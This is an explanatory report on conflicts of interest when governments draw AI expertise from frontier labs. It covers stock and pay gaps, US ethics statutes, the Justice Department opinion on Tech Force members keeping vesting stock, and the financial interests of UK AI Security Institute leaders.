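# Conflicts of Interest When AI Regulators Rely on Expertise from the Frontier Labs

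## Why AI regulators rely on company staff, and what a conflict of interest is

Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI systems need people who understand them, and many of those people work for the companies that the rules would cover. These companies, called frontier labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Labs lend staff to agencies, and agencies hire researchers from labs. Lab employees speak in public about proposed laws, and outside advisers and testers take money that comes from the industry. Some officials own shares in AI companies, and some leave for jobs at the labs, taking their knowledge of government with them. All of these are ties between the people who make or inform the rules and the companies that must follow them. Such a tie is a reason to examine a decision more closely, but it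 does not show that the decision was wrong.

Some of the public bodies involved are not strictly regulators. Britain, the United States and Japan set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024 to test advanced models, but none of the three had regulatory powers, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Congressional staff draft bills but do not enforce laws. Both groups' judgements still influence the rules, so the same concern about conflicts of interest applies to them.

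### What the labs know and what outsiders can find out

Governments lack, among other things, the labs' records. A lab may study a model for months before releasing it. It knows what data it trained on and which methods worked. It has the results of its own safety tests, including those it chose not to publish, and logs of what a model did when something went wrong. Policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave examples of companies withholding such information: OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other companies still released that kind of data, and firms disclosed little about their training data.

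A law or a contract can force a company to hand over records, but the skill to interpret them is harder to get. A report that a model tested below some danger threshold is only as reliable as the testers' effort to draw out the model's abilities, and someone who has never run such a test will struggle to judge how thorough the testers were. This is the main reason governments want people from the labs as well as records.

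Outsiders can still study AI models. Anyone can query a released model, and some companies publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which lets independent researchers examine how it works internally. Universities and non-profit groups also publish a great deal on how models behave. Von Knebel claims in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that the necessary expertise sits almost entirely inside the regulated companies. That seems too strong for the published science of AI, but it is closer to the truth for the newest systems.

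US agencies often invite written comments before they act. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted every source the commenters cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations supplied more research and more legal sources. This counts against the idea that industry wins by overwhelming agencies with technical material, at least in public comments. It is weaker evidence about the frontier labs in particular, because the business category includes every kind of company and a count of citations misses unpublished internal test results.

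As for where the researchers are, Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2024 put the share of new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities who went into industry at about 71% in 2022, against 20% who stayed in academia. In 2011 the two shares had been roughly equal. The figures are a few years old and cover only new graduates, but the gap in headcount since then is hard to miss. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, as Araujo and colleagues reported. (Most of Anthropic's employees are presumably not safety researchers, so this overstates the mismatch in relevant skill.)

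### What the labs pay

Pay explains much of why AI regulators rely on company staff. The General Schedule, the main pay scale of the US civil service, reaches a little under $200,000 a year, although a few special authorities allow more. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, advertised research posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000.

Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That is more than seven years' pay at the top of the federal scale, though a few very large awards may pull the average well above what an ordinary researcher gets.

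The best public figure for pay at Anthropic is its personnel cost per worker. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) divided the company's personnel spending for one quarter of 2026, $1.711 billion, by its 5,300 workers and got about $322,000 each. About $1.1 billion of the total was stock. Without stock, the figure is about $115,000 per worker per quarter, or $460,000 a year, which still includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Comparing it with a civil servant's salary therefore overstates the gap in cash pay. The stock figure probably understates the gap in stock pay, because Anthropic's accounts at that point left out a whole class of share awards.

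Those awards are restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of company shares that the employee receives on a set date if a condition holds, usually that the person still works there. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so it becomes valuable if the share price rises. The promised shares or options vest when they become the employee's own. Someone who leaves early normally loses whatever has not vested.

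According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), most of Anthropic's restricted stock unit (RSU) awards required four years of service, and all of them required a public share sale. The company recorded no expense for the awards until the sale looked probable. The sale took place in November 2026 at $83 a share.

Stock options can give company staff a strong financial reason to stay, as they do for Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. When he joined in 2024, he received 14 million options at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. At the end of 2025 he still had about 8.2 million that he could not exercise, which would be worth about $667 million before tax at the $83 sale price. An executive's package isn't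 typical, but the vesting schedule is ordinary, and a researcher with a thousandth of that sum at stake would still give up more than three years of top federal pay by leaving before the options vested.

### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or loyalty, will unduly influence a professional judgement. This definition closely follows one that the US Institute of Medicine adopted in 2009 for doctors and medical researchers. Whether a conflict exists depends on the circumstances and not on the quality of the judgement. For example, an official who owns shares in a lab has a conflict of interest when deciding a case about that lab, even if the decision is sound.

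In AI, there are four kinds of financial ties. The most visible is current employment. A person on secondment, a temporary posting to government, is still employed by an outside organisation or has a right to return to it. A seconded lab researcher may have to assess rules that bind their own employer, and will work with the same colleagues again afterwards.

The hope of a future job leaves much less evidence. An official who would like to work at a lab in two years may go easy on it without any offer, conversation or document. The same hope could also make an official stricter, because they might want to impress a future employer by being expert and tough. Studies of officials' later careers have found some support for both effects.

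Ownership covers shares, options and RSUs, including unvested ones, because their value also depends on how well the company does. Anthropic itself treats ownership as a threat to independent judgement. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes a trust with the power to elect a majority of the company's directors and says it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested".

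The last kind of conflict comes from funding. A professor, think tank or testing company may have no shares or job at a lab but still depend on its grants, contracts or computing power. This funding can skew the debate even if it changes nobody's opinion. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, "rather than paying them to change their view". The companies' side of the debate then has more professors and more staff. Disclosure by individuals won't catch this very well, because each of them can truthfully report that the money didn't change their views.

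Industry can also influence officials without money. Officials may adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, know and like them, or look up to them. Wei and colleagues call this cultural capture and take its three parts (group identity, relationship networks and status) from earlier work by James Kwak on financial regulation. Their examples include a regulator who used to be an executive and still thinks like one, and a regulator who plays golf with the heads of a trade association. In AI, status seems to be the most important of the three. One interviewee described industry figures who promote "the builders" as the people who really understand AI and therefore know there is nothing to fear. Kwak argued that financial regulators had come to identify with their industry, but none of the interviewees thought this had happened in AI. The interviews took place in early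 2024, however, when fewer lab researchers had moved into government posts. Selling shares does not remove these ties, and it would be odd to require officials to give up their friends.

### When influence becomes capture

Conflict of interest and regulatory capture are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, it is not capture when a lab persuades an agency to adopt a rule that benefits the public, and a bad rule written without industry's help is a policy failure but not capture. Some industry participation is welcome on this view because it gives regulators technical knowledge they would otherwise lack.

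The definition makes capture much harder to establish than a conflict of interest. An employment contract or a share certificate is enough to establish a conflict. To establish capture, one has to show that the industry changed the outcome and that the outcome hurt the public. The second step requires some agreement about what the public interest is, and there is little. When Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should aim for, they got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the other answers varied widely and included innovation, fairness, privacy and competitiveness. Two people who agree on all the facts about a weak rule could therefore disagree about whether it resulted from capture, because one cares most about innovation and the other about preventing harm.

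The 17 interviews took place online in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and other researchers, six with people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three with people at European think tanks, and one with an expert at a British think tank. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The team did not approach anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each person a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time.

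| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selectively sharing information | 9 |
| Status | Deference to people with technical or social standing | 7 |
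| Media capture | Influencing journalists and their outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, hospitality, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately delaying official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Swamping officials with material | 1 |

The interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industry it deals with. Some said it was already pervasive in Congress, two did not consider it a major issue yet, and others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret and officials who had written them.

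The numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, and the most mentioned channel may not be the most damaging. The sample is small, the list may have prompted some of the answers, and people inside the labs might have given a different account. Still, a company can use most of the top channels without having anyone on its payroll inside government. A rule about officials' shareholdings would not affect agenda-setting or ordinary lobbying.

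Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was already captured, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. Most were afraid that rules would be too weak or that there would be none at all. By contrast, in the best-known theory of capture, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, the danger is that established companies welcome heavy regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Only three interviewees raised this effect on competition, and one of them doubted that it applied when training a model can cost a billion dollars anyway.

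### The legal tools

Governments have four standard ways to deal with a financial tie. Recusal means the official stays out of decisions in which they have an interest. Divestment means selling or giving up the holding. A waiver is official permission to work on a matter despite the interest. A cooling-off period is a set time during which people who have left government may not take certain jobs or contact former colleagues on business.

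All of them work less smoothly for people from the labs than for an official with a few shares in an oil company. Recusal can remove a specialist from the questions the agency hired them to answer. Divestment is possible only if the official can sell the holding. Before November 2026, Anthropic employees could sell shares only on special occasions, such as a sale the company ran that April. Even after the flotation, they could sell only 10% on the first day and another 35% after the company published results, and must then schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Some of the limits on selling also cover former employees. Unvested stock is harder to deal with, since its holder doesn't own it yet and can only forfeit it or ask the company for a favour. A cooling-off period discourages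 recruits who expect to go back to industry, which in this field is probably most of them.

In the United States, two criminal statutes cover many of these conflicts of interest. The first, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids an employee of the executive branch to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count as the official's own. So do those of any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job, though merely hoping to work there does not count. A "particular matter" can be a contract, an investigation or a rule aimed at an identifiable group such as frontier AI developers, but not broad policy that affects everybody. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the interest influenced the decision. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up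 to five years if the breach is wilful.

The statute does not cover members of Congress or their staff, the President or the Vice-President. For those it does cover, the official who appointed them can waive it in writing after full disclosure, if the official finds that the interest is unlikely to affect their work because it is too small. The test is looser for members of advisory committees, who can receive a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Regulations also exempt small holdings of publicly traded stock, with a long-standing limit of $15,000 for matters that involve specific companies. This exemption does not apply to stock in a private company, so the legal position of anyone in government with a few Anthropic shares changed when the company went public.

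The second statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, bars federal employees from accepting a salary, or a top-up to a salary, from any outside source as compensation for government work. The outside source also commits an offence by paying it, so a lab can't make up the difference between its own pay and the government's. The statute exempts unpaid officials and "special government employees", who serve no more than 130 days in a year. It also lets officials stay in a former employer's genuine pension, insurance or stock plan. The Justice Department's reading of section 209 matters a good deal for company employees who keep unvested stock while they serve.

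The shortage of expertise also affects the people who apply these rules. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that government conflict reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices don't know the AI industry or what its jobs involve.

### The trade-off

Keeping people with industry ties out of government deprives it of knowledge, but letting them in can make it less independent. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent several former senior officials. They offered useful information from real experience, mixed with points that suited the company. The staffer also observed that congressional offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that the industry is softening the rules from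 within, but it could equally mean that well-informed people are discarding bad ideas, and the observation alone doesn't show which is true.

Some critics would avoid the problem by regulating less. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that technology-specific rules are prone to capture by the largest companies and that the general law of negligence, contract and fraud can handle most of the problems AI raises. But courts would also need technical witnesses, who would often come from the same companies. The argument also depends on how severe capture is. Von Knebel borrows a distinction between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which makes rules worse than they could have been but still better than none.

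The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the government. An agency that pays better, trains its own testers and can demand records from the labs needs to borrow fewer people from them, and its own staff can check what those people say. The trade-off also depends on the task. A lab researcher with unvested stock may be the best person available to explain how a safety test works, but a poor choice to decide whether their own company has passed it.

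## The US Tech Force: company employees in government who keep unvested stock

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, launched a recruitment programme called the US Tech Force on 15 December 2025. Its members spend one or two years in federal agencies, modernising old computer systems and bringing AI into everyday government work. Most are early-career engineers and data scientists. A smaller group are managers who take unpaid leave from technology companies, draw a government salary and can then return to their employer. These managers can keep receiving company stock while they serve, because the Justice Department concluded in March 2026 that this generally does not break the law against outside pay for government work.

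Few Tech Force jobs involve regulating AI. But the Justice Department's reasoning applies to any federal employee on similar leave from a similar company, which could include a lab researcher who helps test AI models or write rules for them.

### Recruits, partners and pay

OPM wanted about 1,000 people in the first group. On launch day, the administration gave a salary range of $135,000 to $195,000, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce*. Jacobs gave a range of $150,000 to $200,000 in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*. The government pays these salaries itself, whereas universities or foundations pay some other advisers.

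Individual agencies hire the members, pay for them and choose their projects. According to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the advertised work includes AI implementation, application development and data modernisation. It does not include testing frontier models, which is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. LawAI thinks such testing would fit the programme well.

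OPM named 29 partner companies at the launch. The list included the frontier labs OpenAI, Meta and xAI, as well as Google Public Sector, Google's government sales arm, but not Anthropic. Nine more companies joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 37 according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* (Synopsys, a chip-design software firm, was on the first list but not the second). Anthropic was still absent, and by then President Trump had banned federal agencies from using its products after a dispute between the company and the Defense Department. The ban came too late to explain Anthropic's absence from the first list.

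The partners provide training and mentors, nominate their own employees for government posts, and promise to consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards. So even a recruit who arrives with no company ties will spend two years learning from possible future employers.

Hiring was slow at first. About 10 people had started work by May 2026 and about 60 by June. In mid-November Kupor put the number at "just about 500 engineers", half the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many were company managers on leave. The original plan was for roughly 100 such managers. The first started in June, at OPM, and FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* described the planned group only as "a small number". So the people who raise the hardest ethical questions may be a small part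 of the programme so far.

### The Justice Department's opinion

Technology workers usually forfeit their unvested restricted stock units (RSUs) when they leave a company, but the stock can keep vesting if they take leave instead. Section 209 bans outside pay for government work, so OPM asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, whether stock that vests during government service counts as such pay. The office advised orally on 4 February 2026 that it generally does not, and gave its reasons on 3 March in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026).

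The lawyers analyzed a hypothetical employee of a hypothetical "Company A", using details OPM supplied after talking to several companies. Company A is a large, publicly traded technology company with many kinds of customers and several federal contracts, including one with the agency where its employee will work. In December 2024, before anyone discussed Tech Force with the employee, the company awarded the employee RSUs that vest in equal quarterly parts over three years, on the sole condition that the employee remains employed there. In January 2026 the employee begins a 12-month government job on unpaid leave from the company, and the stock keeps vesting.

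OPM asked about two versions of the company's leave policy. In one, Company A has a general policy that covers illness, parenthood and other reasons at managers' discretion. In the other, the company has also adopted a "civic leave" policy for public service, open to strong performers who have worked there for at least two years.

OPM accepted that the vesting stock was an outside supplement to a federal employee's salary, so the remaining question was whether it was compensation for government work. The Office of Legal Counsel has long required an "intentional, direct link" between a payment and government work before treating the payment as compensation for that work, and it uses six factors to decide whether the link exists.

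| Factor | Assumed facts in favour of the arrangement | Facts that could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dealings between the agency and the company | Company A has a diversified business, and its contract is probably a small matter for both sides | A small agency with a large contract, or a company that depends on the contract |
| 2. The employee's ability to influence the government for the company | Technical work with no policymaking, and recusal from company matters | Influence over company matters without recusal |
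| 3. A stated intention to pay for government service | Company A will confirm that it has no such intention | Signs that this assurance is unreliable |
| 4. Circumstances that suggest another motive | RSUs reward past work and encourage people to stay | A discretionary stock award close to the employee's nomination |
| 5. The same payments for people outside government | Stock vests during other kinds of leave too | Better benefits for those on government leave |
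| 6. A basis for payment unrelated to government service | Company A set the amounts and dates in December 2024 | Leave on unequal terms for people who go into government |

The lawyers gave little weight to the company's stated intention, since no company is likely to announce that it is paying for government service. They gave a lot of weight to recusal, reasoning that if employees stay out of everything that could affect their company, it matters much less how much business the company does with the agency. OPM had also told them that Tech Force members would work on "discrete technology projects" at grade GS-14, the second highest of the 15 grades on the main civil service pay scale. The lawyers added that a company with unusually close ties to one agency might be wise not to send anyone there, but that the law does not forbid it.

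The leave policy required more analysis. In 2022 the same office had approved an arrangement in which a Stanford University faculty member kept a subsidised mortgage while on leave for government service. Stanford had also granted long leaves for other jobs, such as teaching high school, so the benefit did not look like a reward for joining the government. A company that allows leave only for personal reasons and government service looks worse, because it seems to favour government over other jobs. The lawyers decided that this was relevant but not decisive. They also held that personal leave, such as parental leave, is relevant to the comparison, a point they had left open in 2022 after the Office of Government Ethics questioned it. A company could still get into trouble by giving people on government leave a benefit, such as health insurance, that employees on leave for other jobs don't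 receive.

The central question was what the stock pays for. The lawyers reasoned that the employee had "earned" the RSUs by December 2024, and that Company A was simply counting the year in government as a year of service. They compared this to a 1976 opinion about White House Fellows, who spend a year in government. Under that opinion, a company could count the year towards a fellow's seniority, and so towards longer holidays later, but could not give the fellow paid holiday for the year itself. The lawyers admitted that vesting stock was harder to decide. They also warned that new RSUs granted during government service could sometimes be illegal.

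The word "earned" is a bit generous, because an employee who resigned from Company A in January 2026 would lose the rest of the stock. The award therefore pays for staying with the company as well as for past work. The lawyers acknowledged this and treated it as evidence of an innocent motive, because wanting to keep a valuable employee is a reason to pay that has nothing to do with the government. That is a fair answer under section 209, but a much weaker one to worries about conflicts of interest, since it means the company is paying a serving official to remain attached to it.

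The company's role in choosing who goes was also new. The lawyers knew of no earlier opinion on a company that had directly helped its employee into a paid federal job. They did not think this made the arrangement illegal, but they worried about the timing of stock awards. If a manager gave someone a discretionary award just before or after nominating them, it would look like payment for going. They advised OPM to tell its partners to nominate people only after making any discretionary awards. The company's discretion over leave did not trouble them, because the stock then vests automatically on terms the company had already set.

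The lawyers concluded that the vesting "generally would not violate" section 209, and that the same reasoning covers options that vest purely with time. An unusual award or leave policy could still break the law. But the Justice Department also prosecutes violations of section 209, so recruits whose situation matches Company A's face little risk of prosecution in practice. The lawyers noted in a footnote that their conclusions could apply to other employers and employees in similar situations. Kupor (2026), who plans more exchange programmes, urged readers of *Pounding the Rock at OPM* to look up that footnote.

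### Employees of privately held labs

The opinion leaves out start-ups, which matters for the frontier labs because OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were privately held in March 2026, while Google and Meta were publicly traded. OpenAI may be too large to count as a start-up, but it still differed from Company A, which was publicly traded.

The lawyers said they left start-ups out because such companies may use RSUs mainly to save cash on salaries and tend to have less settled policies. If stock replaces part of someone's salary, the stock that vests in a quarter looks more like pay for that quarter, which the employee has spent working for the government.

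Private companies may also attach a condition to stock awards that Company A did not have. Anthropic's RSU awards, for example, depended on a public share sale. If such a sale happened while an employee was on leave, the employee could receive several years' worth of stock at once, on a date that depended partly on the company's decisions. The lawyers did not consider that situation.

None of this bars employees of privately held labs from joining Tech Force. But they and their agencies' ethics officials have to judge each stock award on its facts, without the assurance that the opinion gives employees of public companies such as Microsoft or Nvidia. A public listing would remove some of the doubt, though not for stock with unusual conditions.

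### A worked example

The opinion doesn't give the value of Company A's stock. Suppose, for illustration, that the December 2024 award was worth $600,000 and the share price then stays the same. The stock vests in 12 quarterly parts of $50,000. By January 2026 the employee has received four parts and has eight left, worth $400,000. Four more vest during the year in government, worth $200,000 in total, which is slightly more than the top Tech Force salary Axios reported.

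If the share price moves by 20% just after the employee starts, the unvested stock gains or loses $80,000, nearly five months' pay even at the top Tech Force salary. Few decisions by one technical manager could move a large company's share price that much, but the example shows how closely the employee's finances follow the company's.

If the employee had to resign from Company A instead, they would lose the whole $400,000. The company could also pause vesting until the employee returned. This would solve the section 209 problem, because the employee would receive no stock during government service. Pausing looks stricter than continued vesting, but it would leave a larger conflict of interest. The employee would have $400,000 exposed to the share price for the entire year, whereas an employee who kept vesting and sold each part as it arrived would have only $200,000 exposed by the end.

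The company could also speed up the vesting, so that the employee owns all the shares before starting and can sell them. The Office of Legal Counsel approved an accelerated award for one federal employee in 2002, partly because the company had made similar agreements with other former employees, for example to divide property in a divorce. Selling the shares would remove the $400,000 stake in the example. But the company would be doing a large favour for someone about to join the government, and an employee who was only on leave would still be returning to the company.

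### Painter's and Brown's objections, and OPM's reply

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, thinks the greater danger is violating section 208, the statute that bars employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. He told Nextgov/FCW, in *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, that advising on AI while owning AI stock "would have been a no-go" in the Bush administration. He would not have wanted an ethics lawyer to have to "babysit" such a person.

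Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), objects to the arrangement as a whole. She thinks people who want to do the government's work should leave their company jobs first. She also asked why the government was replacing technologists it already had with people who might still be "beholden to an outside employer". By June 2026 the government had about 16,700 fewer technology workers than when Trump took office, after counting new hires, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026).

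Kupor replies that almost anyone the government would want from the private sector has a substantial amount of unvested stock or something like it. He wrote that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable" and that restructuring it would be complex. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that he would accept "some modicum of risk" if OPM could contain it. For example, OPM would not put someone from the private sector in a position to make a purchasing decision.

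He is probably right about experienced managers. Few people would give up $400,000 for a one-year job that pays less than half that. But his argument is weaker for the programme as a whole. An OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would probably matter mainly for the 100 or so managers. Early-career recruits make up most of the planned 1,000.

It is also unknown how many managers would refuse the stricter terms, because nobody was recruiting on them. On launch day, seven weeks before the Justice Department's lawyers gave their advice, Kupor told reporters that company employees would keep their stock. Brown's alternative has a limit too, since a person who resigns may still hope to return to the company, and there would be less paperwork showing that tie.

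### Whether recusal can work for AI adoption

At OPM's request, the Office of Legal Counsel assumed that Tech Force members would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company", and it did not decide whether such recusal would be practical. Recusal should be easy for an engineer from Uber who is repairing a tax database, but it is much harder for a manager from OpenAI whose job is to help agencies adopt AI.

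In the spring of 2026, the Energy Department's in-house AI tool, Joulix, ran only on Google's Gemini models, and officials planned to add models from OpenAI and Perplexity. The same office was looking for a data scientist and a software engineer through Tech Force, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. Nothing indicates that either job went to a company employee on leave. But someone on leave from Google would have to stay out of the decision to add OpenAI's models, because Google could lose business. They should presumably also stay out of designing the tests that compare the two companies' models. They could still clean up data or build the user interface, but a Google manager's knowledge of AI models would be most useful in the decisions they could not join.

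Promising that nobody from industry will make purchasing decisions does not fully resolve the conflict of interest. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) explains that, under the regulations, taking part in a matter includes supervising the people who work on it. A manager therefore cannot avoid the conflict by leaving the decision to a junior member of the team while still directing the work. Tech Force teams also report directly to agency heads or their designees, according to LawAI. A manager with that access may influence policy without a formal policymaking role, though the Justice Department's lawyers had counted the lack of such a role in the arrangement's favour.

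Section 208 does not cover general policy, so a recommendation that every agency use more AI may be too general to require recusal, even though AI companies would benefit from it. OPM asked the lawyers to assume a wider recusal, from "any matter" that affects OpenAI, which would include a government-wide push to buy AI. Under that recusal, an OpenAI manager could do little of the work the programme exists to do. Agencies seem more likely to apply only the recusal that section 208 requires, which falls short of the one the lawyers relied on.

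Recusal would work better if agencies gave company managers jobs well away from their employers' products and published the matters they must avoid. Even then, recusal limits only what managers decide, and they may return to their companies with a good understanding of how an agency buys and what it plans to build. Painter and Brown spoke in March, before any of these managers had started work, and neither pointed to a decision that one had distorted.

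### The complaint about Kupor's shares

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, has faced questions about his own stock. In a December 2025 interview he named several of the programme's partners, including the online brokerage Robinhood, without mentioning his financial interest in the company. His disclosure forms show that he sold Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million on 18 June 2026, NOTUS reported in *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* (2026).

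On 21 August CREW, where Brown works, asked OPM's inspector general to investigate whether Kupor had helped to choose Robinhood as a partner, whether the company went through the same selection process as others, and whether he had taken advice from ethics officials. It also asked about any other partner companies in which he or his colleagues held shares. Robinhood is not an AI developer, so the case is less directly relevant to AI regulation than those of senior officials who hold stakes in AI companies.

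The only known response from Kupor's side came in July, before the complaint. An OPM spokesperson told NOTUS that Kupor had agreed to every sale and recusal that the Office of Government Ethics proposed before his confirmation. She said OPM had no financial relationship with Robinhood, so the ethics office had not suggested selling those shares. The ethics office declined to comment.

This response explains why Kupor kept the shares, but not whether he could work on the partnership. The test under Section 208 is whether a matter would directly and predictably affect a company's finances, and an agency can affect them without paying the company anything. In his ethics agreement, Kupor also acknowledged his general duty to stay out of matters in which he had an interest. However, joining a recruitment programme may not have had much effect on Robinhood's finances. CREW documented the shareholding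 and the public promotion, but it did not show that Kupor's shares influenced the choice of Robinhood or that the company's share price rose because of it.

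## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States that hired from the labs

The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's CAISI test the labs' models, whereas the Tech Force mostly helps agencies use AI. Both institutes hired senior people who had worked at those labs. These recruits had left their companies for good, while the Tech Force's managers had jobs to return to. But the recruits could have kept shares they already owned, and they would be judging the work of former colleagues.

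### Ian Hogarth's investments

In June 2023 the British government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding and later became UK AISI. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Hogarth had founded the concert service Songkick and the venture capital firm Plural, and had co-written an annual report on progress in AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, his "connections across the AI sector" would give him valuable insights for the role, so the connections that created his conflict of interest were also part of the reason he was chosen.

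He also had well-known opinions about AI. Two months earlier, in a *Financial Times* essay, he had argued for slowing the race between companies to build what he called "God-like AI".

Hogarth had invested in more than 40 start-ups through Plural, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversees the institute, decided that four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* names them as Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. Anthropic and Stability AI built large AI models, Conjecture was a London company working on AI safety, and Lakera made tools to protect AI applications from attack. These investments gave him different incentives, since strict safety rules might have cost Anthropic money while bringing customers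 to Lakera.

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT considered it out of scope. He arranged not to gain personally from his shares in Stability AI, but DSIT did not explain the arrangement further. Shares in a struggling private company can be hard to sell, which may be why he did not sell these.

The agreement also fixed the price Hogarth received for his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, even if they were worth more on the day he sold them. This mattered because private shares can take months to sell, and AI companies were rising in value quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and at about $18 billion early the next year. Without the fixed price, the chair of a government AI body could have made a large profit from events he had helped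 to bring about.

Other parts of the agreement relied on Hogarth's own conduct. He promised to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with his outside interests. Confidentiality was important because he remained a partner at Plural, and early knowledge of how a lab's next model performs is valuable to an investor. He also agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, and to have no direct economic interest in those companies. DSIT made an exception where he was only a minority, passive investor in a fund.

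The agreement therefore depended a good deal on what counted as "in scope". Hogarth remained a director of Oriole Networks, which develops optical networking for AI data centres and would presumably sell more if companies trained larger models. DSIT could reasonably treat this directorship as outside the institute's work, because the institute tests models and does not regulate data centres. But a chair who influences national AI policy can affect companies beyond those his staff test.

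The register does not give the size of Hogarth's stakes, the dates of the sales or the names of the buyers, but DSIT still published far more about him than is usually public about people who test AI models for a government. Selling the shares largely dealt with the main objection to his appointment, which was financial, but could not change his friendships with company founders or his view that AI development should slow down. Nobody seems to have shown that his investments affected a decision by the Taskforce or the institute. DSIT listed his term as chair as running until 9 December 2025.

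### The British institute's technical staff

Several of the people under Hogarth who set up the institute's technical work came from the labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led work on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led a safety research team at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Christopher Summerfield, a research director, was an Oxford neuroscientist who had also worked at Google DeepMind.

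Leung's influence now extends well beyond testing because she also advises the Prime Minister on AI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026). The institute also has leaders from other backgrounds. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director.

Little is publicly known about what shares UK AISI's staff hold. They are civil servants, so the Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare business interests and shareholdings that they could further through their official position. It also forbids them to take part in decisions that could affect the value of their own investments, so someone with OpenAI shares should not decide whether an OpenAI model has passed a safety test.

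Outsiders cannot easily check how the institute applies that rule, because there seems to be no public register of the shares its technical staff own or the companies they must avoid. The government publishes such details for some of its outside appointees. DSIT's register for Matt Clifford, a venture investor who advised ministers on AI, lists his private shareholdings and mentions that a relative had been on secondment to the department.

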